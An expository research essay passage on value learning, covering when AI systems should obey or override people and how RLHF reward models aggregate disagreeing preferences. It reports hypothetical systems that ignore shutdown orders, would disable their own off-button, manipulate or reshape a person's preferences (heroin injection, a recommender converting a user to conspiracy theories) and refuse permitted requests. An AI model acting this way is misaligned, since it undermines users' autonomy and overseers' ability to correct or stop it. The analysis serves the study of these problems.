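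Carey describes another way a trial period can fail. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a particular good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. During the trial, the person orders the good action every time, and the robot's predictions appear perfect. When the trial ends, the robot performs the bad action every time, because it has recorded that action as the one she always chose. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore her orders to shut down.

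Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey in the long run, but they think it is critical that robots "err on the side of obedience" until the models are better.

### Changing the person instead of disobeying her

A system can also override someone by changing what she orders, without refusing any of her orders. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives examples ranging from manipulative advertising to forced brain surgery. An appendix proposes a way to distinguish such interference from legitimate help.

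Their definition uses *regret*, the value a person loses by following one policy instead of the best one for her reward. A system overrides her reward if it puts her in a situation where what she does has high regret:

regret = value of the best thing she could do there − value of what she does there

Both values come from her own reward. An informative advertisement helps her choose what she wants, so it leaves her with little regret, whereas a manipulative one leads her to buy something that is bad by her own standards.

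In one example, a system can secretly inject someone with heroin. If it doesn't, she will enjoy a feast. If it does, she will choose more heroin. What is good for her could be pleasure, in which case heroin is worth 1 and the feast 1/3. Or it could be enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people would generally regard as genuine, in which case the feast is worth 1/2 and heroin 0. A third possibility is a "twisted" reward, which counts pleasure if she has been injected and enjoyment if she hasn't.

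Someone who rationally pursued pleasure would choose heroin even without the injection, and someone who rationally pursued enjoyment would choose the feast even after it. Neither matches what she does. Three explanations do:

| Explanation of her behaviour | Value to her if injected | Value to her if not | Regret after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always chooses rationally, and her reward is the twisted one | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
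| The injection controls her choice, and her reward happens to be the twisted one | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The injection controls her choice, and her reward is enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the first two explanations, a system acting in her best interest should inject her. The injection is an override only under the third, where its regret is 1/2.

A system that assumes people are approximately optimal in every situation can't consider the last two explanations, because they require her to stop choosing rationally after the injection. When she consistently chooses heroin, the system infers that she now wants it. It therefore calculates that her regret is zero and that it hasn't overridden her. The regret definition can show that the injection overrode her only if her true reward is already known, and the main theorem of the same paper is that behaviour alone can't reveal that reward.

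### Why an easily satisfied person is attractive to a system

In the heroin example, some doubt about the twisted reward is often enough to stop the system. If the system assigns the twisted reward probability p, injecting her has an expected value of p and leaving her alone has a value of 1/2, so it leaves her alone as long as p is below 1/2.

But the system in this example had only one drug to offer. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system able to choose a person's new reward can look for one that is very easy to satisfy and whose pursuit does little damage by her old standards. Even a small probability that the new reward is legitimate can then be enough for the system to override her.

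Suppose her current life has a value of 50. The system could change her into someone who is delighted with very little, whose life would be worth 100 by her new standards and 49.8 by her old ones. It assigns only a 1% probability to the new standards being the right ones. The expected value of changing her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8, or about 50.3, so the system changes her.

If the person is not fully rational, the system can gain even without giving her a new reward. It gains by turning her into a perfect maximiser of the reward she already has, because she currently gets less of it than she could. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as the darker side of the argument for disobedient robots. They write that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible "would take control away from an irrational human".

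The same incentive can arise in a system that has no uncertainty about people's rewards and only tries to keep them satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one gives him a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives him +100. His total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third step onwards. A system that maximizes Bob's total reward over more than two steps will therefore convert him.

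Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version for a simple case in which the change is permanent. If the changed person could be more satisfied, on average, than the original person could ever be, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for example, increases a reader's satisfaction now and reduces it later, so a system that ignores the future has the strongest incentive to show it.

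### What the regret definition misses

The regret definition correctly identifies the injection as an override if the person's reward is enjoyment. It gives stranger answers in ordinary cases.

The driver described earlier asks for the river road only because she wrongly believes that the motorway is usually jammed. If the assistant does as she asks, she loses eight minutes on average by her own standards, so her regret is positive. If it ignores her and takes the motorway, her regret is zero. The definition therefore counts obeying her, but not refusing her, as an override.

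Armstrong and Mindermann accept the first of these results. Their definition has no neutral starting point, so a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. This has some merit, since an assistant that knew what someone wanted and stood by while she failed to get it would not be a good one. But the definition can't distinguish neglect from coercion, and a system built to minimise regret would have a reason to interfere with everyone. They acknowledge in a footnote that the formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

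One possible fix is to check whether a person's behaviour still depends on what she wants. Someone who is bad at choosing would behave differently if her reward were different, though she might always pursue it poorly. The person injected with heroin would choose heroin whatever her reward was. The driver who is wrong about the traffic still controls her own choices by this measure, but she loses that control if the assistant refuses to follow them.

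The definition also assumes that regret can be measured against a single reward. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget this and order a burger. The assistant has to override either her earlier request or her current one. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing rewards a system should serve. Using the original reward can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown, and using the final one rewards the system for manipulating them. The most cautious option allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, so in many cases the system does nothing. All eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use.

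Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a system that tries to keep a person able to achieve many different things she might want, rather than infer what she does want. To measure this ability, they take the probability that she would achieve each possible goal if she tried, discounted for delay. In the version they favour, they square these probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2.

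A driver who can choose either road home has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If the assistant always takes the motorway, she has log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits, even if she wants the motorway. If it follows her request nine times out of ten and otherwise takes the other road, she has log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.7 bits. On this measure, an override reduces her power even when it gives her the better road, a loss the regret definition failed to capture.

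Because the approach still allows for mistakes, such a system would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, since an accidental order doesn't help the person reach her goal. But it would eventually obey, because otherwise she couldn't reach the goal at all. In one example, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1%. The best policy is to ask for confirmation once, which by the paper's formula raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time brings no further gain.

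Heitzig and Potham derive these theoretical results for people who are either Boltzmann-rational or choose the best option except for occasional random slips. A person with a systematic bias might confirm the same mistake every time. Heitzig and Potham also find that the system would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because losing its help would permanently reduce people's power.

### When a refusal is justified

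Blind obedience isn't safe either. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over if the owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A car that always obeyed would hand over control in both cases. A car that treats every input as a noisy choice might make the opposite mistake and dismiss the owner's attempt as a slip.

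A guide dog faces a similar problem when its handler tells it to walk into the road in front of a car. Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model this as a game in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. The handler proposes an action, and the dog either carries it out or blocks it by staying where it is. The handler can recognise actions that lead directly to the goal, but only the dog can tell which of the others are dangerous. The dog gains a point for blocking a dangerous action and loses one for blocking a safe action or carrying out a dangerous one. Its best strategy is to block dangerous actions and obey all others.

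This kind of override needs much less information than the navigation assistant's. The dog doesn't have to know where the handler is going or why, because it relies on a fact about the road that the handler can't see. It also only blocks an action, without substituting another, so the handler can choose again. The navigation assistant has no such fact, and refuses the river road because of a theory about what the driver wants, which she knows better than it does.

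Even so, the model assumes that the dog never misjudges a danger. Hornig and Mirsky also identify *safety traps*, situations from which no safe action ever leads to the goal. There the dog can keep earning points by blocking one dangerous order after another, while the handler stays safe but never reaches the goal. If a safe route to the goal exists, the handler can avoid the trap by insisting on that route, because the dog then loses a point each time it refuses.

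Overriding a person is harder to justify when the aim is their general well-being. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that machines should learn to override commands selectively in favour of people's long-term well-being. To do that, a machine must judge what is good for a person, which again means relying on an inferred reward that may be wrong. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a household robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The robot may be right about the harm, but the owner, unlike the handler at the roadside, probably knows about it already. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who would have the standing to decide what counts as flourishing in such cases, whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions, and leaves the question open.

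*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* proposes that a machine able to refuse an order should also have a chain of command through which the user can overrule its objection. In another of its examples, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital, and the passenger forces it to turn. In the model of Milli and colleagues, by contrast, a repeated order is just one more noisy observation. With a chain of command, the driver who wants to see the river would have to ask twice instead of ten times.

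## Is an unusual choice a mistake or a different preference?

The driver's choices alone don't show whether she asked for the river road by mistake or because she wanted it, and the same is true of a crowd's choices.

### Sixty people choose A and forty choose B

Suppose 100 people each choose once between A and B, and 60 of them choose A. On the Boltzmann account, they all share one reward, A is better for everyone, and 40 people chose B by mistake. With a β of 1, this split implies that A is worth ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, more than B. If B is worth 0, people who choose for themselves get an average of 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.24. A system that gives everyone A raises the average to 0.41.

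But perhaps nobody made a mistake, and 60 people want A while 40 want B. Each person values their preferred option at 1 and the other at 0. If they choose for themselves, they all get 1. A system that gives everyone A lowers the average to 0.6, because the 40 people who wanted B get 0.

| Explanation of the split | Average value if people choose | Average value if everyone gets A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is better off with A, and 40 slipped | 0.24 | 0.41 |
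| 60 want A and 40 want B | 1 | 0.6 |

The two rows use different units, so values can be compared only within a row. When the system overrules the minority, it helps in one row and does harm in the other.

More data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish a mistake from a different preference, because a 60/40 split among a million people fits both explanations exactly as well as the same split among 100. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when two explanations predict the same anonymous choices, any test based on those choices is wrong at least half the time under one of them. A system that treats the 40% as mistaken is therefore relying on its designers' assumption rather than on the data.

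### Where the two readings come from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person draws a new scale of values at random each time she chooses, then picks the option that scale ranks highest. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explained why this idea appeals to economists. The mathematics is the same if each person has fixed values that differ from other people's and the researcher samples people at random. The same statistics can therefore come from one person whose values change or from many people who each follow their own fixed values without ever making a mistake.

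This became *random utility theory*. McFadden recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), that before the 1960s economists modelled a single representative consumer and attributed any departure from the model to measurement error. Random utility theory attributed the variation to the people themselves. Its random term stands for what the researcher can't see, which is how Train's standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, defines it.

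McFadden tested the approach on the BART railway in the San Francisco Bay Area before it opened. The official forecast was that the railway would carry about 15% of work trips. His team surveyed individual travellers, predicted 6.3%, and found in 1975 that the true figure was 6.2%. He admitted in Access Magazine that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. The team could predict how many commuters would keep driving without knowing whether those commuters were making a mistake, but they would have needed to know that to judge what was good for them. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a reward learned from comparisons supports no conclusions about welfare unless there is a reason to interpret it as what people value.

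Value learning adopted the formula but usually interprets the noise in the opposite way, as error. Jeon and colleagues, whose defence of the formula appeared in the first section, use "expected error" for the gap between a person's choices and the best ones available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a person with a low β as "highly irrational". It also mentions a 2017 method that assumes people follow the formula 90% of the time and answer completely at random otherwise.

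Some models do allow for different preferences. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) gives each option a public utility, which is the same for everybody, and a private utility, which is unique to each person. But a system that maximises only the public utility ignores the private utility just as it would ignore an error.

Some unusual choices are mistakes, and others reflect different preferences. McFadden came to accept that people make "mistakes in perception", such as paying more attention to parking charges than to the depreciation of their cars, although both cost them money. He had already written in his 1976 survey that the random term should reflect variations in both tastes and perceptions, so the economists' noise term has always allowed for some error.

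### What could tell them apart?

The most direct test is to ask the same people again. If all 100 share one reward and make errors independently, each has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, so a person's two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If instead 60 people want A and 40 want B, nobody's answer changes. Saravanan and colleagues prove more generally that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ, measures how much of the disagreement is lasting.

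Some people have no preference but must pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing people to choose between two options they can't tell apart produces answers that look like errors, although they would have made no error if they could have declined. Suppose 20 of 100 people want A, and the other 80 toss a coin. About 40 of the coin-tossers pick A, so about 60 people choose A in total.

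| The 100 people | Choose A | Change their answer when asked again | Decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All better off with A, and prone to slips | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 60 want A, 40 want B | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 want A, 80 have no preference | 60% | 40% | 80% |

A designer should average out slips, give people with different wants different things, and ask the undecided for more information. Saravanan and colleagues simulated the choice among these responses with up to 64 pairs of repeated answers per question, and the same number of answers from people who were allowed to decline. Only a rule that used both kinds of data reliably picked the right response. With ordinary choices alone, the rule did little better than guessing. They built the simulated people to match the theory, so the result confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence of how real people answer.

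Designers rarely have such data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that a search found few collections of comparisons that record who gave each answer. PRISM, a large set of rated chatbot conversations, has one participant per conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying the raters.

Another test is to add an option, which requires no repeated answers. McFadden discusses people who are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony and are then offered a second bicycle in another colour. We would expect half to still want the pony, but the Boltzmann formula predicts that only a third will, because it treats the three options as separate and equally good. In the 60/40 example, adding a near-copy of A should cut B's share to 25% if people are Boltzmann-rational, but leave it at 40% if 40 people simply want B.

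If it does stay at 40%, that rules out mistakes made independently about each option. It doesn't rule out all mistakes, because someone who is wrong about bicycles in general will be wrong about both bicycles.

Rankings of three or more options carry more information than choices between two. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that, when annotators differ, pairwise choices can't reveal the mix of preferences among them, and rankings of at least three options are necessary. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' ratings of AI-generated graphics, uses rankings to look for cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Three equal factions that rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB produce such a cycle. If people share one order and differ only through mistakes, cycles should be rarer than in random rankings, whereas factions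 with unrelated tastes should make them more common. The test would miss the 60/40 split, though, because the larger of two factions wins every vote.

### Consistent mistakes and changeable wants

Even a perfect record of a person's repeated choices isn't enough to separate her mistakes from her preferences, because she can make the same mistake every time and what she wants can change from one evening to the next.

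| | She chooses the same way each time | Her choices vary |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses what she wants | A lasting taste | A want that depends on the occasion |
| She chooses something else | A bias or a false belief | A slip |

Repeated questions can separate lasting choices from passing ones (the table's columns), but a system deciding whether to override someone has to distinguish mistakes from preferences (its rows). A driver who wrongly believes that the motorway is always jammed will ask for the river road every evening, and a repeat test will count this as a lasting preference. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that lasting disagreement may arise simply because two people read the instructions differently. People may also remember their first answer and stick to it, which would make a slip look like a settled preference, though the proofs assume that they don't.

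A consistent preference can also look like random error. Suppose the driver wants the river road whenever it is still light when she leaves work, which happens on 40% of evenings. An assistant that doesn't record the daylight sees her choose the motorway 60% of the time in no apparent order. Her choices on two randomly picked evenings differ 48% of the time, just as they would if she took the river road by mistake on a random 40% of evenings.

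If a person's choices seem random until the assistant starts to record the daylight, they weren't random, but they may still have been mistakes, because mistakes can follow patterns too. If she pressed the wrong button whenever she was tired, a record of her sleep would predict her choices just as well. If nothing the assistant records explains her choices, the reason may be something it doesn't record. As Armstrong argues, behaviour fits any reward unless one assumes something about the person's rationality.

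The distinction between mistakes and preferences also affects how a system should choose its questions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. They compared random questions with active learning, which uses the answers so far to pick the most informative next question. When the simulated people had fixed values but made more mistakes on closely matched patients, the better of the two active methods learned faster than random questioning. When people's values varied from answer to answer, active learning was more efficient only if the variation was small.

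### When a different taste counts as a low skill

Some researchers try to account for disagreement by letting the amount of noise vary between people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward and multiply it by a scale that depends on recorded traits such as age or gender.

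The scale replaces β in the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike β, it can be negative, which means the annotator tends to pick the worse answer. Liu and colleagues interpret a scale of zero or below as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior".

This may be a fair description of someone who clicks carelessly or tries to sabotage the data. But suppose older annotators choose A nine times in ten and younger ones choose B just as often, because that is what each group likes. The model fits perfectly if A is better by 2.2, older annotators have a scale of 1 and younger ones have a scale of −1. It fits just as well if B is better by 2.2 and the signs are reversed. To rule out such ambiguities, Liu and colleagues fix part of the scale in advance. If an analyst does this by setting one group's scale to 1, the other group comes out as adversarial, whichever group the analyst picks.

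A group can get a low score even if it disagrees with the majority about only some things. Suppose everyone prefers correct answers, but 60% of annotators like them short and 40% like them long, with equal strength. Half the comparisons test correctness and half test length. No single scale can describe the smaller group, which agrees with the majority on one kind of question and disagrees on the other. The best fit gives its members a scale of zero, as though they answered at random, even though they are as careful as anyone else.

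Economists have argued about this for years. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose consider models of choices such as how travellers weigh time and money. If one traveller responds twice as strongly as another to both, she may care twice as much about them, or her choices may be half as noisy, and an analyst can't tell which from the data. If she responds twice as strongly to time but not to money, a difference in noise alone can't explain it, because noise would affect both responses equally. Stronger responses to both therefore suggest less noise, but don't prove it, since people who care more about time may also care more about money.

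Hess and Rose conclude that models which let both tastes and noise levels vary at random can't separate the two, and that such models fit better only because their curves are more flexible. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, add that a common older model already allows for differences in noise, along with every other pattern of correlated tastes. Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the noise level to measured traits, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, but warn that an unmodelled difference in taste can still appear as a difference in noise in these models, as happens with the annotators who like long answers.

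Even when people share a reward, the noise in their choices may vary between questions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that choices then reveal only the size of the reward gap between two options relative to the noise on that question. A system can't tell from a 60/40 split alone whether the gap is 0.41 on an ordinary question or 4.1 on a question with ten times the noise.

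### Can one subtract the mistakes?

Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what is good for people while accepting that people make mistakes. One of the field's best-known proposals is Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Roughly, it counts X as better for a person than Y if she never chooses Y when she could have X, and it leaves the two unranked when her choices conflict. An analyst may then set aside particular choices, but only with evidence that the person misunderstood what she was choosing. The paper's example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no traffic and step into the road, which nobody takes as evidence that they wanted to be hit by a car.

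Bernheim and Rangel's rule is far more cautious than the Boltzmann model, but it often gives no answer. The driver took the motorway on nine evenings and the river road on one. Under the Boltzmann model, the navigation assistant assigns a probability close to 1 to the motorway being better for her. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank the two roads unless there is separate evidence that she was confused when she chose one of them.

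In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to the wider project of recovering a person's true preferences by removing the effects of her psychology, which they call purification. They argue that purification assumes a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty shell, and that no one has shown such an agent exists.

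Infante and colleagues discuss a man in a cafeteria who takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. He knows what cake is and has reasoned correctly, but seeing it first makes him want it more. Someone trying to purify his preferences of error would say that he really prefers one of them and that the layout sometimes misleads him, but it is hard to name the mistake. They argue that a person with unlimited knowledge, attention and self-control could still want the cake more when he sees it first, so removing every error might not leave a single preference.

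If they are right, more data alone won't fix the problem for value learning. Skalse and Abate's theorems measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one, but the man in the cafeteria may not have a true reward. If he doesn't, a system that infers one has made up a preference and attributed it to him.

### Values that one number cannot hold

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether a reward function can represent what a person values at all. One of their technical objections is that a reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the state includes a record of the promise. An engineer can add that record, but has to anticipate the need for it.

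Some values also have no common measure. In one example, a woman must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, even though they aren't equally good to her. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If the two were equally good, the improvement should settle the choice, but a slightly higher salary abroad might not help her decide.

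The Boltzmann model cannot represent this. If people in her position split evenly, the formula gives both options the same value, which implies that it makes no difference which one they get. A system could conclude that it may as well choose for her, even though this may be the most important decision of her life.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where she can, and then decides. The driver may always value both a quick journey and a pleasant one, but time matters more when she has a child to collect, and the view matters more on a free evening. Both choices come from the same values, and neither is a departure from a fixed ranking of the roads. A system that only counts how often she takes each road will not learn how her choice depends on the circumstances.

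They do accept that people err, and want systems to allow for limited time and attention when interpreting a choice. Preferences would then reflect how we would act if we were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". This is close to the purification that Infante and colleagues reject, and it raises the same question, because more thought may not lead the man in the cafeteria to a single answer. But their overall proposal relies less on this idea than purification does. They think an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, agreed with the people it affects, instead of maximising an inferred reward. Such an assistant might take the road the driver asked for without working out what she truly prefers.

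### Preferences that change

A person's preferences can also change permanently. Someone who drove home by the motorway for years may come to prefer the river road, and her old choices are then poor evidence of what she wants now. Carroll and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, let the reward function change over time, so a choice can be right by the standards she had when she made it even if it is wrong by her current ones. A model with one fixed reward has to treat either her old choices or her new ones as mistakes.

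Preferences can change quickly when people face unfamiliar questions. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that a person's first few answers to moral dilemmas may be inconsistent with each other. They simulated people who, after some comparisons, simplified their rule to save effort, added a consideration they had overlooked, or changed their minds completely. When the change was drastic and the problem had many features, active learning did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes did worse, because it still chose questions based on outdated answers. Inconsistent early answers may not be mistakes, since people may still be working out what they think.

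### Mistakes by the person's own later judgement

The critics have a strong case against assuming a hidden, consistent reward, but that doesn't mean every choice is what the person wants. If a stranger pulls a visitor to London out of the path of a bus, the visitor will thank the stranger. We can explain this without an inner rational agent, because she now knows where the traffic comes from and judges that she was about to make a mistake.

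Cass Sunstein, who with Richard Thaler popularised "nudges" to steer people's choices, argues in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018), a response to Sugden, that nudges can make people better off by their own judgement. He says some people have a clear goal and a nudge helps them reach it, as satellite navigation helps a driver who wants the fastest way home. Others recognise that they lack self-control and welcome help. He also describes a third group, who would be content with whatever they were steered towards, or whose later opinion depends on the steering. For them, asking whether they are better off by their own judgement doesn't settle what to do.

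That third group limits how far a system can rely on later approval. In the example from the previous section, Bob is happy to receive conspiracy theories once the recommender system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. His approval can't justify the change, because the change produced it. The visitor's gratitude is better evidence, because the rescue prevented an accident she already wanted to avoid and didn't give her new values.

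The driver's later judgement of the river road would be good evidence too, but she can't form that judgement if the assistant keeps her on the motorway. Suppose the assistant takes the river road and asks her about the trip when she gets home. She may say that she pressed the wrong button, that she wouldn't have gone that way if she had known the motorway was clear, or that she enjoyed the view. Her answer could be mistaken, but unlike a count of her past trips, it bears on whether she got what she wanted.

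## What happens when one reward is fitted to people who want different things?

An assistant with one driver can at least ask her afterwards whether she liked the river road. A company that trains a chatbot usually pools comparisons from many people and fits a single reward model to all of them, without including who made each comparison in the model's input. The model gives each answer one score, even when people disagree about which answer is better.

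### The scores count votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which answers get the higher scores when there is unlimited data. They treat the annotator's identity as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but that the learning system doesn't see. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating another option:

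Borda(a) = average of P(a over b) across the options b

Here P(a over b) is the share of all comparisons between a and b that a wins, whoever is judging.

The proof uses the fact that the fitted scores make each option's predicted win rate equal its actual one, because if an option won more often than predicted, raising its score would make the data more probable. All options face the same opponents, and the predicted win rate rises with the score, so an option that wins more must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the matching condition to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

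Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. Nobody in the population holds its full ranking of B, A, C.

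C could be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Without C in the data, A would come first, because it beats B 60 to 40. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the winner can depend on how many versions of each answer the developers happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide how to measure closeness.

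The theorem also assumes that the model can score each answer independently. Real reward models compute scores from features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that a reward that is a weighted sum of features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong.

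Training the chatbot on these scores can magnify small differences. Standard training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(k × the gap in their scores), where k measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose people split 60/40 between two answers, which gives a gap of 0.41, and the original chatbot gave both equally often. The trained chatbot gives the more popular answer 60% of the time if k is 1, and 98% of the time if k is 10.

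### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns in training to mention the grant less. The richer students gain a little, but the poorer ones may never learn how they could afford college.

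The original example has no figures, so the following ones are invented. Suppose 80% of students each lose 1 from hearing about the grant, because it wastes their time, and 20% each gain 10. The change in *average utility*, the average of what each student gets by her own standards, is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

Telling everyone about the grant is therefore better on average. But if students answer without mistakes, four in five comparisons favor the alternative, and the reward model scores it ln 4, or about 1.4, higher. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000 each, because a comparison records which option a student prefers but not how strongly.

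### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the vote count and the average agree if people's disagreement looks the same for every option. They measure disagreement by the difference between a random person's utility for an option and that option's average utility. If these differences are independent across options and share a distribution that isn't too unusual, the fitted reward ranks the options by average utility. Careless errors often meet this condition. The grant case doesn't, because students disagree strongly about hearing of the grant and hardly at all about the alternative.

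Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study a different condition, symmetric disagreement. For everyone who values an option some amount above the average, someone else values it the same amount below. The majority in each pair then favours the option with the higher average utility. A standard reward model can still get the order wrong, as B's victory over A suggests, so they fit the scores by counting only how many comparisons the scores get the wrong way round, ignoring by how much.

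The researchers tested their method on simulated people modelled on real users, without requiring symmetry. The standard reward disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12% of comparisons, while the reward from their method disagreed on 8%. The method would not help the students in the college-aid example, where a large group loses a little and a small group gains a lot.

Aouad and colleagues also show why strong preferences count for so little. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the feature differences between options follow a normal distribution, the standard fit recovers an average of people's feature weights in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of her answers. People with strong preferences answer more predictably, so they count less. Someone who splits 73/27 on a comparison has a variance of about 0.2, compared with about 0.01 for someone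 who splits 99/1.

In the simplest example, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and 30% prefer the other by a larger amount M. With β = 1, the first option wins just over 51% of comparisons even if M is a million.

### Comparisons alone can't reveal the average

A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that turns comparisons into one definite reward, there is some population whose average utility it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited data. The college-aid example shows why. If the poorer students gained 2 instead of 10, the comparisons would be identical, but the average change would be −0.4 and the right decision would be to leave the grant out.

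One might hope that people's slips would give the strength of their preferences away, since the Boltzmann formula says that people slip less when more is at stake. This helps only partly. Compare two populations with β at 1:

| Population | How often the grant information wins | Average gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares either way | 50% | 0 |
| 20% gain 10 and 80% lose 0.51 | 50% | 1.6 |

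Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs exist whenever the probability of choosing an option is a nonlinear function of the utility gap, as it is in the Boltzmann model.

More information about each person can resolve the ambiguity. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator instead of one are enough to identify the mix of preferences. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the time each person takes to answer. They model a decision as evidence drifting towards one of two boundaries, faster when the person's preference is stronger. They prove that a system can recover the average utility gap from one choice and one response time per anonymous person.

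On simulated data and an existing dataset of choices between earlier and later payments, the response-time method did as well as one given the boundaries in advance. A method that used choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data it had. But the main result assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If some people are simply hasty, the system may treat their speed as a sign of strong preference. The standard datasets for training chatbots also don't record response times.

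### A reason to lie

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that under Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the three-answer example, the 60% who like A best get B if they answer truthfully. If they instead claim to prefer C to B, B wins only 40% of its comparisons with C, and its average falls from 70% to 40%. A still averages 60% and C rises to 50%, so A comes first.

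*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that keep track of which labeller gave which answers and are designed to serve every labeller. It shows that a single dishonest labeller can make the outcome of one such method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating her interest in a feature that no one, including her, cares about.

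If a method gives labellers no incentive at all to lie, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of labellers. This follows from a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular labeller or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labellers' estimated rewards. This leaves labellers little to gain from lying, but only if further assumptions about the available policies and the data hold.

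### How much can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical" user, invented to explain everybody's comparisons at once. They ask how badly a chatbot trained to please this user can serve the real ones. Their measure is *distortion*:

distortion = average utility of the best policy ÷ average utility of the learned policy

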